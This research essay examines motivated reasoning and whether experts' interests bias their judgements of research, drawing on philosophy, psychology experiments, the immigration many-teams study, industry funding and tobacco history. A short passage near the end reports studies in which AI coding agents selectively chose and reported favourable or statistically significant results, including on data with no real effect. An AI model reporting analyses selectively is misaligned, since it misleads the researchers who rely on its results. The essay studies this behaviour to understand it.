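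If a disinterested author cites two failures and no successes, that is some evidence that successes are rare. The same list from someone who wants the project stopped is weaker evidence, because that author might have left out the successes even if there were many. Readers can use the author's motive to decide what to look for. Readers of the 1990 letters should have looked for genes that did lead to treatments, and readers of Dulbecco's article for genes that didn't.

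A one-sided list doesn't prove a motive either. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) describes a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason asked people to work out a hidden rule for sets of three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6. They proposed other sets, and he told them whether each one fitted the rule. Some participants mostly proposed sets that would fit their own guess, though they may have had no wish for that guess to be right. Similarly, an objector who mentions only failures may just have looked for failures, without wanting a particular result. The reader has to look for the missing cases either way.

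Nobody has time to check every claim. Ballantyne thinks this is why people judge sources by their biases. A sensible compromise is to use motives to decide which claims to check first, and to ignore motives when assessing the claims that survive the check.

### Beliefs with motivated origins

An objector may come to suspect their own motives. Suppose a biologist realises that fear of losing a grant helped convince them that sequencing was premature. Philosophers disagree about whether learning this about a belief should make people less confident in it.

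Some explanations of a belief don't undermine it. In *You just believe that because* (2010), White believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. Silva (2016) points out that learning the cause of a belief can even strengthen it, as when someone discovers that the fact itself caused their belief. Explanations are troubling when the cause has no connection to the truth, but Carter and McKenna, in *Skepticism Motivated*, count White among the philosophers who doubt that even these pose much of a threat.

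The doubters have a point, because almost every belief has some accidental cause, such as the university a person attended. If that were enough to undermine a belief, we would have to give up nearly all our beliefs. People are often troubled because those who attended other universities believe something different, but then the disagreement should worry them, rather than the accidental cause.

Katia Vavova defends a middle position. On her principle, which Carter and McKenna quote, people must lower their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the reasoning under suspicion. Fear for a grant counts against the biologist's belief if people with that fear often get such questions wrong, and roughly in proportion to how often they do. In effect, the biologist should discount their own belief as much as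 they would discount the belief of a stranger with the same stake. This fits the calculation above, in which a motive matters only because it changes the error rate.

Going over the argument again may not be enough. Ballantyne compares the situation to a pilot at high altitude who knows that lack of oxygen can ruin someone's reasoning while leaving it feeling normal. The pilot can't restore confidence in a fuel calculation by repeating it. An oxygen detector would help, because it doesn't depend on the pilot's brain. For the biologist, the nearest equivalent is probably a competent colleague with nothing at stake.

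Carter and McKenna go further than Vavova. They argue that motivated reasoning can leave a true belief unjustified even when the evidence is good and the believer never learns of the motive. They imagine Rae, who trusts only French mapmakers. She dismisses good evidence for a claim when she finds it in an Italian's work, but accepts the claim when she later finds the same evidence in a Frenchman's. Her belief now rests on good evidence, but she accepts that evidence only because of its author's nationality, so they conclude that she isn't justified. They say the same of someone who accepts climate science only because the people around them approve of it. They concede that real people form beliefs in more complicated ways.

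Even if they are right, this is a criticism of Rae and doesn't weaken the evidence. Someone who can examine the evidence doesn't need to ask why Rae accepted it, but anyone who has only her word should be wary, because she would have rejected the same claim from an Italian.

People tend to examine evidence against their views more critically than evidence for them. Psychologists often treat this as a sign of motivated reasoning, but Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, argued in 2008 that it can be reasonable. Time is limited, and a result that conflicts with what we believe needs more explaining than one that fits. People who look harder at it will find more flaws and alternative explanations, and they are then right to give the result less weight.

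The defence has limits. Suppose half of all studies on some question have a serious hidden flaw. A biologist spends an afternoon on an unwelcome study and finds a flaw, then spends five minutes on a welcome study and finds none. The biologist is right to discount the first study but would be wrong to treat the second as sound, because five minutes would probably not have revealed a flaw, and the chance that it has one is still close to 50%. The defence also works better for improbable claims than for merely unwelcome ones. A threat to someone's grant may be a good reason to check a claim carefully before acting on it, but it doesn't make the claim less likely to be true.

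### Charges that fit anyone

One worry is that we can find a motive for anyone. If the same financial interest would "explain" both opposing and supporting the genome project, it gives us no reason to discount one position more than the other.

Even when both sides are biased, accusing the other side of bias helps neither. Suppose one expert, with the 70% error rate, calls a problem intractable, and another, with an equally strong bias the other way, calls it tractable. Their statements cancel out, and a reader who started at 50% stays there. A reader who suspects both equally has no reason to side with either and has to look at the arguments.

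There is also evidence that people make these charges too readily. Ballantyne reviews research on the "bias blind spot", the tendency to see bias in others much more than in oneself. One cause is that people judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by looking inward, which doesn't reveal most biases. Disagreement makes this worse. In one experiment he cites, American and Canadian students thought the US president more self-interested if they opposed his decision to invade Iraq than if they agreed with it. Other experiments found that people sometimes overestimate how biased others will be.

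Ballantyne rejects the argument that someone who disagrees with me must be biased if I am right and they are as able and well informed as I am, because anyone could use it to dismiss any opponent, including one who knows more.

People are more candid about some motives than others. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that the blind spot disappeared when people had moral reasons for favouring a belief. Participants recognised that moral concerns had influenced their judgement, and thought they should. So when one side of a dispute thinks it irresponsible to ignore a danger and the other thinks it irresponsible to spread alarm, asking people whether they would feel wrong to change their minds might produce an honest answer. Asking about money or status seems less likely to.

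The worry is justified for charges that rest only on a possible motive, but some charges have better support. According to Ballantyne, the accuser needs good reason to think that the factor biases this kind of judgement and that it applies to the person accused. The accuser also has to look properly for anything that might counteract it. Aksel's father, for example, might be a professional contest judge who has trained himself not to favour his own students. If the same factor applies to the accuser, the charge discredits both of them.

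In disputes over research, the hardest part is showing that the motive changes what people say. One way is to compare people who have a stake with equally informed people who don't, as researchers have done with industry-funded findings. Another is to see whether someone's position changes when their stake changes. Private documents that contradict a public statement are stronger evidence of what the speaker believed, though they don't show whether the belief was correct.

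Institutions can sometimes avoid having to ask whether a person's motive has distorted their judgment. Journal editors and university deans step aside from decisions in which they have a stake, so nobody has to prove that they would have decided badly. This is harder to arrange in a new field, where nearly everyone competent to judge the work has something to gain or lose from it.

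## Laboratory experiments on motivated reasoning

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to tell how much a motive has changed what an expert says, because nobody can observe the same expert without the motive. Experimenters can better estimate a motive's effect by giving two groups nearly identical material, arranging for one group to dislike its implications, and comparing the groups' judgements.

### Capital punishment and saliva tests

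In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and invited back 48 who held strong and consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding. Students rated each study from −8 to 8 after reading its details, its critics' complaints and the replies.

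*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) presents the original results alongside its own replication, which used the same procedure with 118 people online. The table shows how well each group thought the two studies had been done.

| | In favour, 1979 | Against, 1979 | In favour, replication | Against, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
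| Study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Gap in favour of the agreeable study | 3.1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

In experiments 35 years apart, both sides preferred the study that agreed with them, by similar margins. Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern.

Lord and his colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence drives people further apart, but that conclusion has held up less well. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty reported moving 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents 1.7 points further against. But the students were estimating their own change of mind, and there was no control group because they had all read the same mixed evidence. Guess and Coppock note that no replication has found polarization when researchers instead measured attitudes before and after the reading. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence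 on Attitudes*, called polarization real but infrequent.

Guess and Coppock also ran a larger experiment that randomly assigned how many studies on each side a person read. Among liberals, each study that found deterrence raised belief in it by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Among conservatives, each study that found none lowered belief by about 0.5 points. People can therefore rate an unwelcome study poorly and still learn from it, so a scathing review of a new field's first results doesn't prove that the results left the reviewer's opinion unchanged.

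In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied how long people keep checking an answer. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* relays the psychologist Dan Gilbert's account of the experiment. Participants thought they were taking a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants who believed that no change meant they had the deficiency waited longer before accepting the result. They were also more likely to repeat the test, thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have spoiled it, and rated it as less accurate.

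In another of their experiments, participants turned over cards to learn how intelligent a student was. According to Gilbert's account in Decision Science News, participants who liked the student kept turning cards, looking for something nice to say, while those who didn't stopped after a few.

The saliva result can also be explained without motivated reasoning. Most participants presumably expected to be healthy, so a deficiency was surprising as well as unwelcome, and a person who wanted only the truth might well check a surprising result twice. They might also recheck because wrongly accepting that they have a dangerous condition could be much worse than spending another minute on the test.

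### How wishes could change a judgement

Hutmacher and colleagues describe two accounts of what happens in experiments like these. In the first, Kunda's, people's wishes change the rules and comparisons they use. People might judge a politician they dislike against how politicians ought to behave, and one they like against how other politicians actually behave. Both comparisons are reasonable, but choosing between them based on whether one likes the politician is biased.

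On the second account, associated with Ditto, wishes mainly change how hard people think. People look quickly at good news but examine bad news thoroughly, and usually find something wrong with it. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found this in two experiments. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, did more to refute them, and then judged them weaker.

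A critic of the genome project could have changed either the standard of judgment or the effort spent checking claims. The critic might have judged the proposed sequence against the cures medicine needed, but ordinary grants against the papers they produced. Or the critic might have checked every assumption in the sequencing budget, but none behind the claim that a thousand small grants would do more good. Supporters could have done the same in the project's favor, and one person could have done both.

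How to correct the bias depends on its cause. If people put in uneven effort, making them spend as long on the case they like as on the one they don't should help. If they switch standards, more effort may only give them more standards to choose from, so someone has to set the standard before they see the case.

Wishes might also affect what people remember and what they choose to read. Kunda's example of the hopeful student relied on selective memory, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a small average effect and large differences between studies. Reading habits are hard to interpret, because someone may read the other side's work to rebut it. Hutmacher and colleagues think the clearest evidence comes from how people evaluate information they are given.

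People can also reject a question altogether. *Morally offensive scientific findings* (2026) suggests that people offended by a finding may demand more proof, think less of the research, or deny that the inquiry was legitimate. Denying legitimacy is the closest of these to calling research premature, although the paper is about findings that offend people rather than projects that might fail.

### Solution aversion

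In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) tested in four studies whether disliking a remedy makes people doubt the problem. The first three used surveys and experiments to examine why Republicans in the United States were especially sceptical of environmental science. Campbell and Kay attributed part of this scepticism to a conflict between Republican values and commonly proposed remedies, such as regulation. In the fourth study, on crime, supporters of gun control were the ones who doubted the problem when they disliked the remedy.

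In the climate experiment, participants read a scientific forecast of warming and a proposed remedy. For some the remedy was taxation or government regulation, and for others it was new technology promoted through the free market. IFLScience reported that 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast when it came with regulation, and 55% when it came with the market remedy.

Those percentages come from press coverage, not the paper, so they are only a rough guide. The samples were also small, with 120 to 188 people per experiment. If 60 Republicans read the climate material, 30 per version, the 95% confidence interval for the 33-point gap would run from about 10 to 56 points. An effect would be likely, but its size would be very uncertain. Campbell and Kay thought larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture, according to Duke Today (2014).

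The result looks like bias because a remedy is normally not evidence about how much the planet will warm. But a Republican who reads a forecast attached to a call for regulation may trust the forecast less because they suspect its author has a political aim. This would be a judgement about the source, possibly a poor one, and it needn't involve any wish about the climate.

The same thing could happen in disputes over early research, even when people don't care about the research itself. A manufacturer who expects that studying a risk will lead to a ban may come to think the study is premature, while a campaigner who already wants the ban may come to think it is overdue.

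### Telling wishes from prior beliefs

Few psychologists dispute that people show biased assimilation, which means rating evidence more highly when it agrees with their views. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) calls the effect well established. Psychologists still disagree about whether it happens because of what people want to be true.

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, give the sceptical argument in terms of Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical account of how to revise a belief in light of new information. In their model, a belief is a best guess with some uncertainty around it, σ₀. A new report gives a value, x, and the person has a view of how unreliable the report is, σₓ. If both uncertainties follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the new best guess is an average weighted towards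 whichever seems more certain:

new guess = (old guess/σ₀² + x/σₓ²) / (1/σ₀² + 1/σₓ²)

Suppose two biologists have no preference about how long sequencing the genome will take. Both estimate 100 years, with an uncertainty of 40 years, and then read an engineer's report that it will take 20. The first biologist trusts engineers and gives the report an uncertainty of 20 years. The second thinks engineers always promise too much and gives it an uncertainty of 80 years. Weighting each estimate by the inverse square of its uncertainty lowers the first biologist's estimate to 36 years and the second's only to 84.

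A third biologist fears for a grant and distrusts the report only because it is unwelcome. Like the second, this biologist may give the report an uncertainty of 80 years and end up at 84. An observer who sees their estimates before and after they read the report can't tell the two biologists apart, which is called observational equivalence.

If the same engineer had estimated 150 years, the second biologist would have been just as suspicious, but the third would have found the engineer credible. Druckman and McGrath argue that when people want only to be accurate, their judgment of a report's quality doesn't depend on whether it agrees with the belief in question. It can still depend on their other beliefs, including whom to trust.

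Druckman and McGrath find that most research on climate opinion can't rule out the possibility that people are reasoning sensibly. In one experiment, Republicans read one of eight messages calling for more government action on climate change, and three of the messages made them less supportive. They may have been resisting what they didn't want to hear, but someone who thinks a speaker is well informed and has opposite interests can also sensibly do the reverse of what the speaker recommends. Druckman and McGrath think there is little clear evidence on whether motivated reasoning is common or rare.

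Assigning people to groups at random does not solve the problem either. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise the two most common designs. In "outcome switching", the experimenter describes the same method to everyone but changes the result, roughly as Lord and his colleagues did. In "party cues", everyone reads the same information, but the experimenter changes which party endorses it. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but switching the result makes it more surprising as well as less welcome, and changing the endorsement may change how reliable the information seems. The difference in ratings could therefore come from surprise or perceived reliability rather than motivation.

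The criticism applies to a large body of work. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) is a meta-analysis of experiments in which people judged information that was as similar as possible except for which side it favoured. It pooled 51 experiments, according to *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022). Celniker, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, accepts that many of these experiments can't rule out the explanation that people were trying to be accurate.

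Which explanation is right also matters in practice. A good pilot study may change the mind of a funder who distrusts a new field's methods. If the funder wants the field to fail, they will probably find something wrong with the pilot study too, and the field's supporters would do better to look for a different funder.

### Messages that carry no information

One way around the problem is to give people messages from which they should learn nothing, so that any change in their judgement needs another explanation. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) did this with about 1,000 people in the United States, using questions on nine political and social topics such as crime under President Obama, refugees and violence, and racial discrimination in hiring.

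Participants first answered each question with the median of their beliefs, a number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. Participants didn't know which, and had to estimate the chance that it was True News.

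The message gives a Bayesian no help with this. Someone who thinks the truth is equally likely to be higher or lower must also think that True News is equally likely to send either message, and so is Fake News. Thaler's formula for updating has an extra term for motivation:

logit P(T | x) = logit p + log[P(x | T) / P(x | F)] + φ[m(T, x) − m(F, x)]

T means that the source is True News, F that it is Fake News, and x is the message. The starting probability of True News is p, and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The second term on the right is the ordinary Bayesian response to evidence, which in this experiment is log(½ ÷ ½), or zero. In the last term, m measures how attractive the person finds each possibility, and φ measures how strongly that attraction affects their answer. For a Bayesian φ is zero, so their answer stays at p whichever message they receive.

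On average, participants rated messages favouring their own party 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages favouring the other party (standard error 0.6 points). The effect was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics was between the two. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and a plan registered in advance, and the main results held.

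A 9-point gap is clear evidence of a bias, but not of a very strong one. If the two ratings were 54.5% and 45.5%, each message would have moved people about as much as evidence 1.2 times as likely under one possibility as under the other. Moderately good evidence pointing the other way would outweigh this effect.

The design depends on people reporting their medians correctly. If participants thought there was a 54.5% chance that the truth lay on their party's side of the number they gave, perhaps because they had adjusted their answer to look moderate, and both sources were equally likely at the start, a perfect Bayesian would produce the same 9-point gap. Thaler checked this and found that people with skewed beliefs who misreported their medians did not account for the results. This makes the explanation less likely, but an error of only 4.5 percentage points would be enough to produce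 the gap.

Participants also trusted messages that reinforced their mistakes more than messages that corrected them, but only on topics where Thaler expected motivated reasoning. Although the messages were worthless as evidence, participants who revised their answers were more likely to move away from the average answer than towards it.

### Judging the method before the result

Another approach is blinded evaluation, in which some people judge the quality of a study's method before they learn which side its result helps. Because they haven't seen the result, they can't adjust their rating to suit it. *Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) reports four studies that use this approach, with 4,010 participants in total.

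In one study described in Celniker's dissertation, participants read about research on whether capital punishment reduces murder rates. In another, they read about research on whether trigger warnings reduce people's anxiety before they see distressing material. Beforehand, the researchers asked participants how much they supported the policy, to measure preference, and how effective they thought it was, to measure prior belief. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to rate the methods of the research they read about either before or after learning its result.

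In every study, earlier views influenced ratings more among participants who knew the result than among those with similar views who didn't. Preferences and prior beliefs each had an effect after the researchers controlled for the other. Most of the bias came from marking down unwelcome research rather than praising welcome research, which fits the idea that people look harder at bad news. Hiding the result while participants rated the research also affected how credible they later found an unwelcome result and how much it changed their minds.

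A critic could reply that a result can be evidence about the method that produced it. If a bathroom scale gives an adult's weight as 20 kilograms, we should conclude that the scale is broken. Similarly, someone with strong grounds for thinking that the death penalty deters murder might reasonably take a contrary result as a sign that the study was flawed.

This works for flaws that the reader can't see, but much less well for features that the study describes openly. Celniker therefore asked about specific features of the method instead of relying on a general impression. It is hard to think of an unbiased reason why a given sample size should be adequate only when a study agrees with you.

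Separating preferences from prior beliefs is harder than showing that knowing the result affects people's ratings. As Hutmacher and colleagues point out, people may say a policy works because they like it, or like it because they think it works. A few survey answers also measure beliefs imperfectly, so some of the influence of belief may appear in a statistical analysis as an influence of preference, or the reverse. Celniker and Ditto give good evidence that knowing the result biases ratings, but weaker evidence on how much of the bias comes from preferences.

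### What psychologists still disagree about

Hutmacher and colleagues think that motivated reasoning is real and robust, but that its causes and workings remain unclear. For example, researchers disagree about whether careful thinkers are less prone to it. Some studies find that they are, some find that careful thinkers use their abilities to defend what they already think, and others find no stable differences between people. One recent proposal is that wishes can affect what people look at and how they examine it, but not the final step of updating a belief.

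There is a deeper disagreement about what counts as biased. One view, much like Kelly's, is that it is reasonable to be harder on evidence that conflicts with well-founded beliefs. Another is that the quality of a study has nothing to do with whether anyone likes its result. Experiments can show which rule people follow, but not which one they should follow. So if supporters of a project show that its critics examine favourable evidence more harshly, they still have to show that this is unreasonable, which may depend on how the critics formed their beliefs.

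Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, offers a mathematical model in which beliefs are unconscious decisions. The mind first works out how probable each hypothesis is given an observation, O, in the ordinary Bayesian way. It then adopts the hypothesis with the highest expected value:

V(A) = Σ V(A, H) × P(H | O)

Here A is the hypothesis a person might accept, H is the one that is true, and the sum runs over the possible values of H. In Rigoli's example, a person gives climate change a 20% probability. Accepting it would be worth 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false, so its expected value is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If the rival hypothesis that climate change is a hoax has an expected value of 2, the person will sincerely believe in climate change despite its low probability. The head of an oil company, who would lose a lot by wrongly accepting climate change, may believe the opposite on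 the same evidence.

In Thaler's model, people behave as if they had received an extra signal in favour of what they find attractive, and this bias serves no purpose. In Rigoli's model, the bias depends on what a person stands to gain or lose, so changing the payoffs should change the belief. Hutmacher and colleagues cite experiments in which rewards for accuracy reduced motivated reasoning somewhat. That fits Rigoli's model, but other theories would predict it too. Rigoli aimed to clarify the idea rather than test it, and says the debate over whether motivation affects belief at all is far from settled.

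The setting may matter as much as the person. In two survey experiments, Kim found that even unwelcome evidence persuaded partisans when nothing had stirred up their feelings about the other side (*Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*). If this carries over to disputes about research, people may accept an awkward fact more easily in a quiet review meeting than during a public letter-writing campaign.

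### From averages to a single objector

None of these experiments can show that a particular person is biased. Thaler's 9-point gap is an average, and it would be the same whether everyone had a gap of 9 points or one person in ten had a gap of 90 points and the rest had none.

The participants also differed from the people who usually object that research is too early or too hard. Lord and his colleagues chose students with strong views, so their results probably overstate the effect in people who care less. In most later experiments, members of the American public spent a few minutes at most judging political questions in which they had no professional stake. A scientist assessing a proposal in their own field knows far more, but may also have far more to lose. There is separate evidence on whether practising researchers show the same bias.

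Hutmacher and colleagues list topics on which researchers have demonstrated motivated reasoning, including capital punishment, gun control, veganism, climate change, nanotechnology, video games, the COVID-19 pandemic and quotas for women. None of the topics they list concerns whether a research project is feasible or should wait. The closest question in the experiments described here is Celniker and Ditto's, about whether a policy works, but they used the answers to predict bias in judging studies, not to find out whether wishes had affected the answers.

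Motivated reasoning probably biases judgements of feasibility to some extent. Hutmacher and colleagues report that it is especially common when information is ambiguous, and evidence about whether an untried method will work is often very ambiguous. But the effect could be much larger or smaller than those measured with political questions. A direct experiment could borrow the blinded design. Reviewers would read a study plan and estimate its chance of producing a clear answer, half of them before learning whose budget or policy the answer would threaten and half afterwards.

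## Interests and caution among working scientists

Experimenters have occasionally tested whether a study's conclusion affects how professional researchers judge its methods. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two examples. In 1975, Abramowitz and colleagues asked psychologists to review one of two manuscripts about student activists who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts were identical except that one reported higher well-being among the activists than among other students, and the other reported lower. Left-leaning psychologists gave the first version higher ratings. Finseraas and colleagues later showed Norwegian researchers a fictitious study of relations between majority and minority groups, and the researchers rated its design more highly when its conclusion suited left-liberal views. Like most laboratory experiments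 of this kind, these can't show whether people favored the conclusion they wanted or the one they expected. They do suggest that trained experts still let a conclusion affect their view of a method.

### Seventy-one teams with the same data

Borjas and Breznau asked whether politics also affects scientists' own research. They used data from an earlier project in which 158 researchers in 71 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, each researcher said whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams then received the same international survey data, reproduced a published study that had found no effect, and extended it however they thought best, producing 1,253 statistical models.

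Each model estimates how much support for the welfare state changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. A tenth of the estimates were below −7.1 percentage points and a tenth were above +5.2, so researchers could find evidence in the same data that immigration greatly reduces support or greatly increases it.

| | Anti-immigration teams | Moderate teams | Pro-immigration teams |
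|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Average estimate, in percentage points | −1.9 | −0.8 | +1.4 |
| Average score from blind reviewers | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

The two camps' average estimates differ in the expected direction, but the 3.3-point gap is small compared with the spread of the estimates. The difference is clearer at the extremes. 11.9% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams' estimates.

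When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' disciplines, skills, experience and size, the gap grew to 8.5 points. Five choices of method accounted for about two-thirds of it:

- whether to combine several survey questions into one measure
- whether to count all immigrants in a country or only net arrivals each year
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
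- whether to include every available country
- whether to add the 2016 survey

No single choice made much difference, but some combinations did. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive ones. The results barely changed when Borjas and Breznau accounted for whether researchers had believed the hypothesis beforehand. This suggests that the differences came from researchers' preferences rather than their expectations, although a few survey answers are a crude measure of either.

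Other participants graded each team's method without knowing whose it was or what result it had produced, and they rated the moderate teams' methods highest. Strong views may have led teams to choose worse methods. But the graders may also have preferred conventional methods, which tended to reproduce the original finding of no effect.

Borjas and Breznau call their evidence exploratory. The project wasn't designed to test for ideology, and researchers' politics couldn't be assigned at random. Only nine teams counted as anti-immigration, and a team needed just one member with such views to qualify. The data also don't include the models that teams tried and dropped, so we can't tell whether anyone searched for a preferred answer, knowingly or not.

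Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but disputed the conclusion. They found that the adjustment for disciplines had in effect left out 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis. If only one team has a particular mix of disciplines, the adjustment absorbs that team's results, so they don't affect the estimated influence of politics. When they corrected for this, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

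Each side ran many models to show that it was right. Borjas and Breznau found an effect, by a fairly lenient standard of significance, in 88% of 883 models. Auspurg and Brüderl found no effect in 81 of 84 models, according to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that quotes their comment. The three exceptions were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

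In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error false and stand by their conclusions. In a preprint version, Breznau and Borjas (2026) also question the critics' impartiality, pointing out that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found problems in all of them. That record is a reason to seek a second opinion, but the critics may have chosen studies that looked weak. The data and code are public, so other researchers can rerun the models without settling who is biased.

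A result that depends on how an analyst groups four of 71 teams is weak evidence that ideology matters. The estimates vary widely however the teams are grouped, and that spread shows how much room a biased researcher would have to reach a preferred estimate.

AI agents let researchers watch the steps that were hidden in the human project. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the same immigration question, a short statement of a pro- or anti-immigration belief, and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round, then diverged as the agents decided what to try next. Their choice of which model to report widened the gap further, to 72% of the gap among 42 human teams.

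An anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent got almost the same negative result. The first took it as evidence, while the second blamed differences between countries and added controls. Psychologists describe the same pattern in people, who check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. The pattern was difficult to spot afterwards. Miao and colleagues asked three experts to review each of 40 analyses of this question and three others, and in 31 cases at least two of the three found no major error.

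An agent told what to believe may only be role-playing, however. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, found selective reporting when they asked agents only for one compelling finding. On simulated data with no real effects, one newer agent reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time and another did so 88% of the time. With data from a well-known economics paper, one model was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, but another consistently chose the same analysis.

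### Who paid for the research

Financial interests are easier to study than political ones, because outsiders can often find out who paid. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, from the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-funded drug and device studies with those funded by others. The industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked. If half of independent studies favoured the product, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

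Some of this difference may be innocent, because companies prefer to fund trials of drugs they expect to succeed. But a company can also compare its drug with a weak rival, or with too low a dose of a strong one. Such a trial can mislead even if it is well run, because the bias is in the choice of comparison.

In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found a far larger difference among 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 articles whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with ten of the other 75. After Barnes and Bero accounted for the articles' quality, topic, date and peer-review status, industry ties were the only factor that predicted this conclusion.

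Passive smoking is harmful, so authors with ties to the industry were wrong 94% of the time, and the others 13% of the time. These error rates determine how much a reader should trust an expert's conclusion. Imagine a reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that passive smoking was harmless. Reading an article that called it harmless should have raised that to 52% at most if the author had industry ties, even if such authors would always have said so when it was true. If the author was independent, it should have raised it to about 87%, assuming independent authors would have said so 90% of the time when it was true.

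The 94% figure doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind, because companies could have sought out authors who already doubted the danger. That possibility makes no difference to a reader deciding how much weight to give the articles, but it matters a great deal to anyone accusing a particular author of changing their view for money.

Review articles may also leave more room for bias than clinical trials. A trial has a protocol and a measured outcome, while the author of a review chooses which studies to include and how seriously to take their flaws. A judgement that a problem is too hard or too early is much more like a review than a trial. I therefore expect a strong interest to distort it more than the 1.27 suggests, although the tobacco industry, whose whole business was under threat, is an extreme case.

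### Strategic doubt in the tobacco industry

Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, which let historians compare what the companies said with what their staff believed. In 1958, scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American companies and research institutes and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" when it set out its strategy in a 1969 memo.

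Tobacco companies usually called for more research on smoking and rarely told the public that it was premature. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to support research into tobacco and health. The body they set up, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, funded scientists for over four decades. Much of its money went to general work on subjects such as genetics and immunology. That work was unlikely to settle whether cigarettes caused cancer, and in the meantime the companies could keep saying that the science was unfinished.

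In the early 1980s, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, two scientists at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, which suggested that it was addictive. The company stopped them from publishing the work and closed their laboratory in 1984, without publicly arguing that such research was too early or too hard.

So the best-documented campaign of strategic doubt provides little direct evidence about the objections in this report. It does show that people with an interest at stake can favour or oppose research depending on what it would delay or bring about. A manufacturer facing regulation gains from calling for more studies if regulators will wait for them, but from calling those studies premature if they would trigger regulation. Whether someone calls for research or objects to it therefore doesn't prove whether they are acting in good faith.

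### After a leading scientist dies

Established scientists have an interest in their own approach staying dominant. In a 2019 paper, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin examined what happens to a field when such a scientist dies. They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active with similar fields whose leaders had lived.

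After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published less in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published over 8% more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Good ideas had apparently been available, but few people pursued them while the star was alive.

Few of the stars had held posts at journals or on grant panels that would have let them block rivals directly. Many outsiders seem to have stayed away by choice, perhaps because they expected a hostile reception or thought they couldn't compete with the star. Outsiders were also less likely to enter when the star's surviving collaborators controlled funding or journals, or when the people in the field were closely connected.

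This is good evidence that a leader's presence affects which ideas other people try. It is weaker evidence of motivated dismissal, because the effect could occur without anyone calling the outsiders' ideas premature. An outsider who said in those years that the field had no room for a new approach might have been honestly describing their own career prospects.

### Why grant reviewers mark down risky work

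Most grant reviewers have little to gain or lose from any one proposal. If they still judge untried ideas harshly, self-interest is probably not the main reason.

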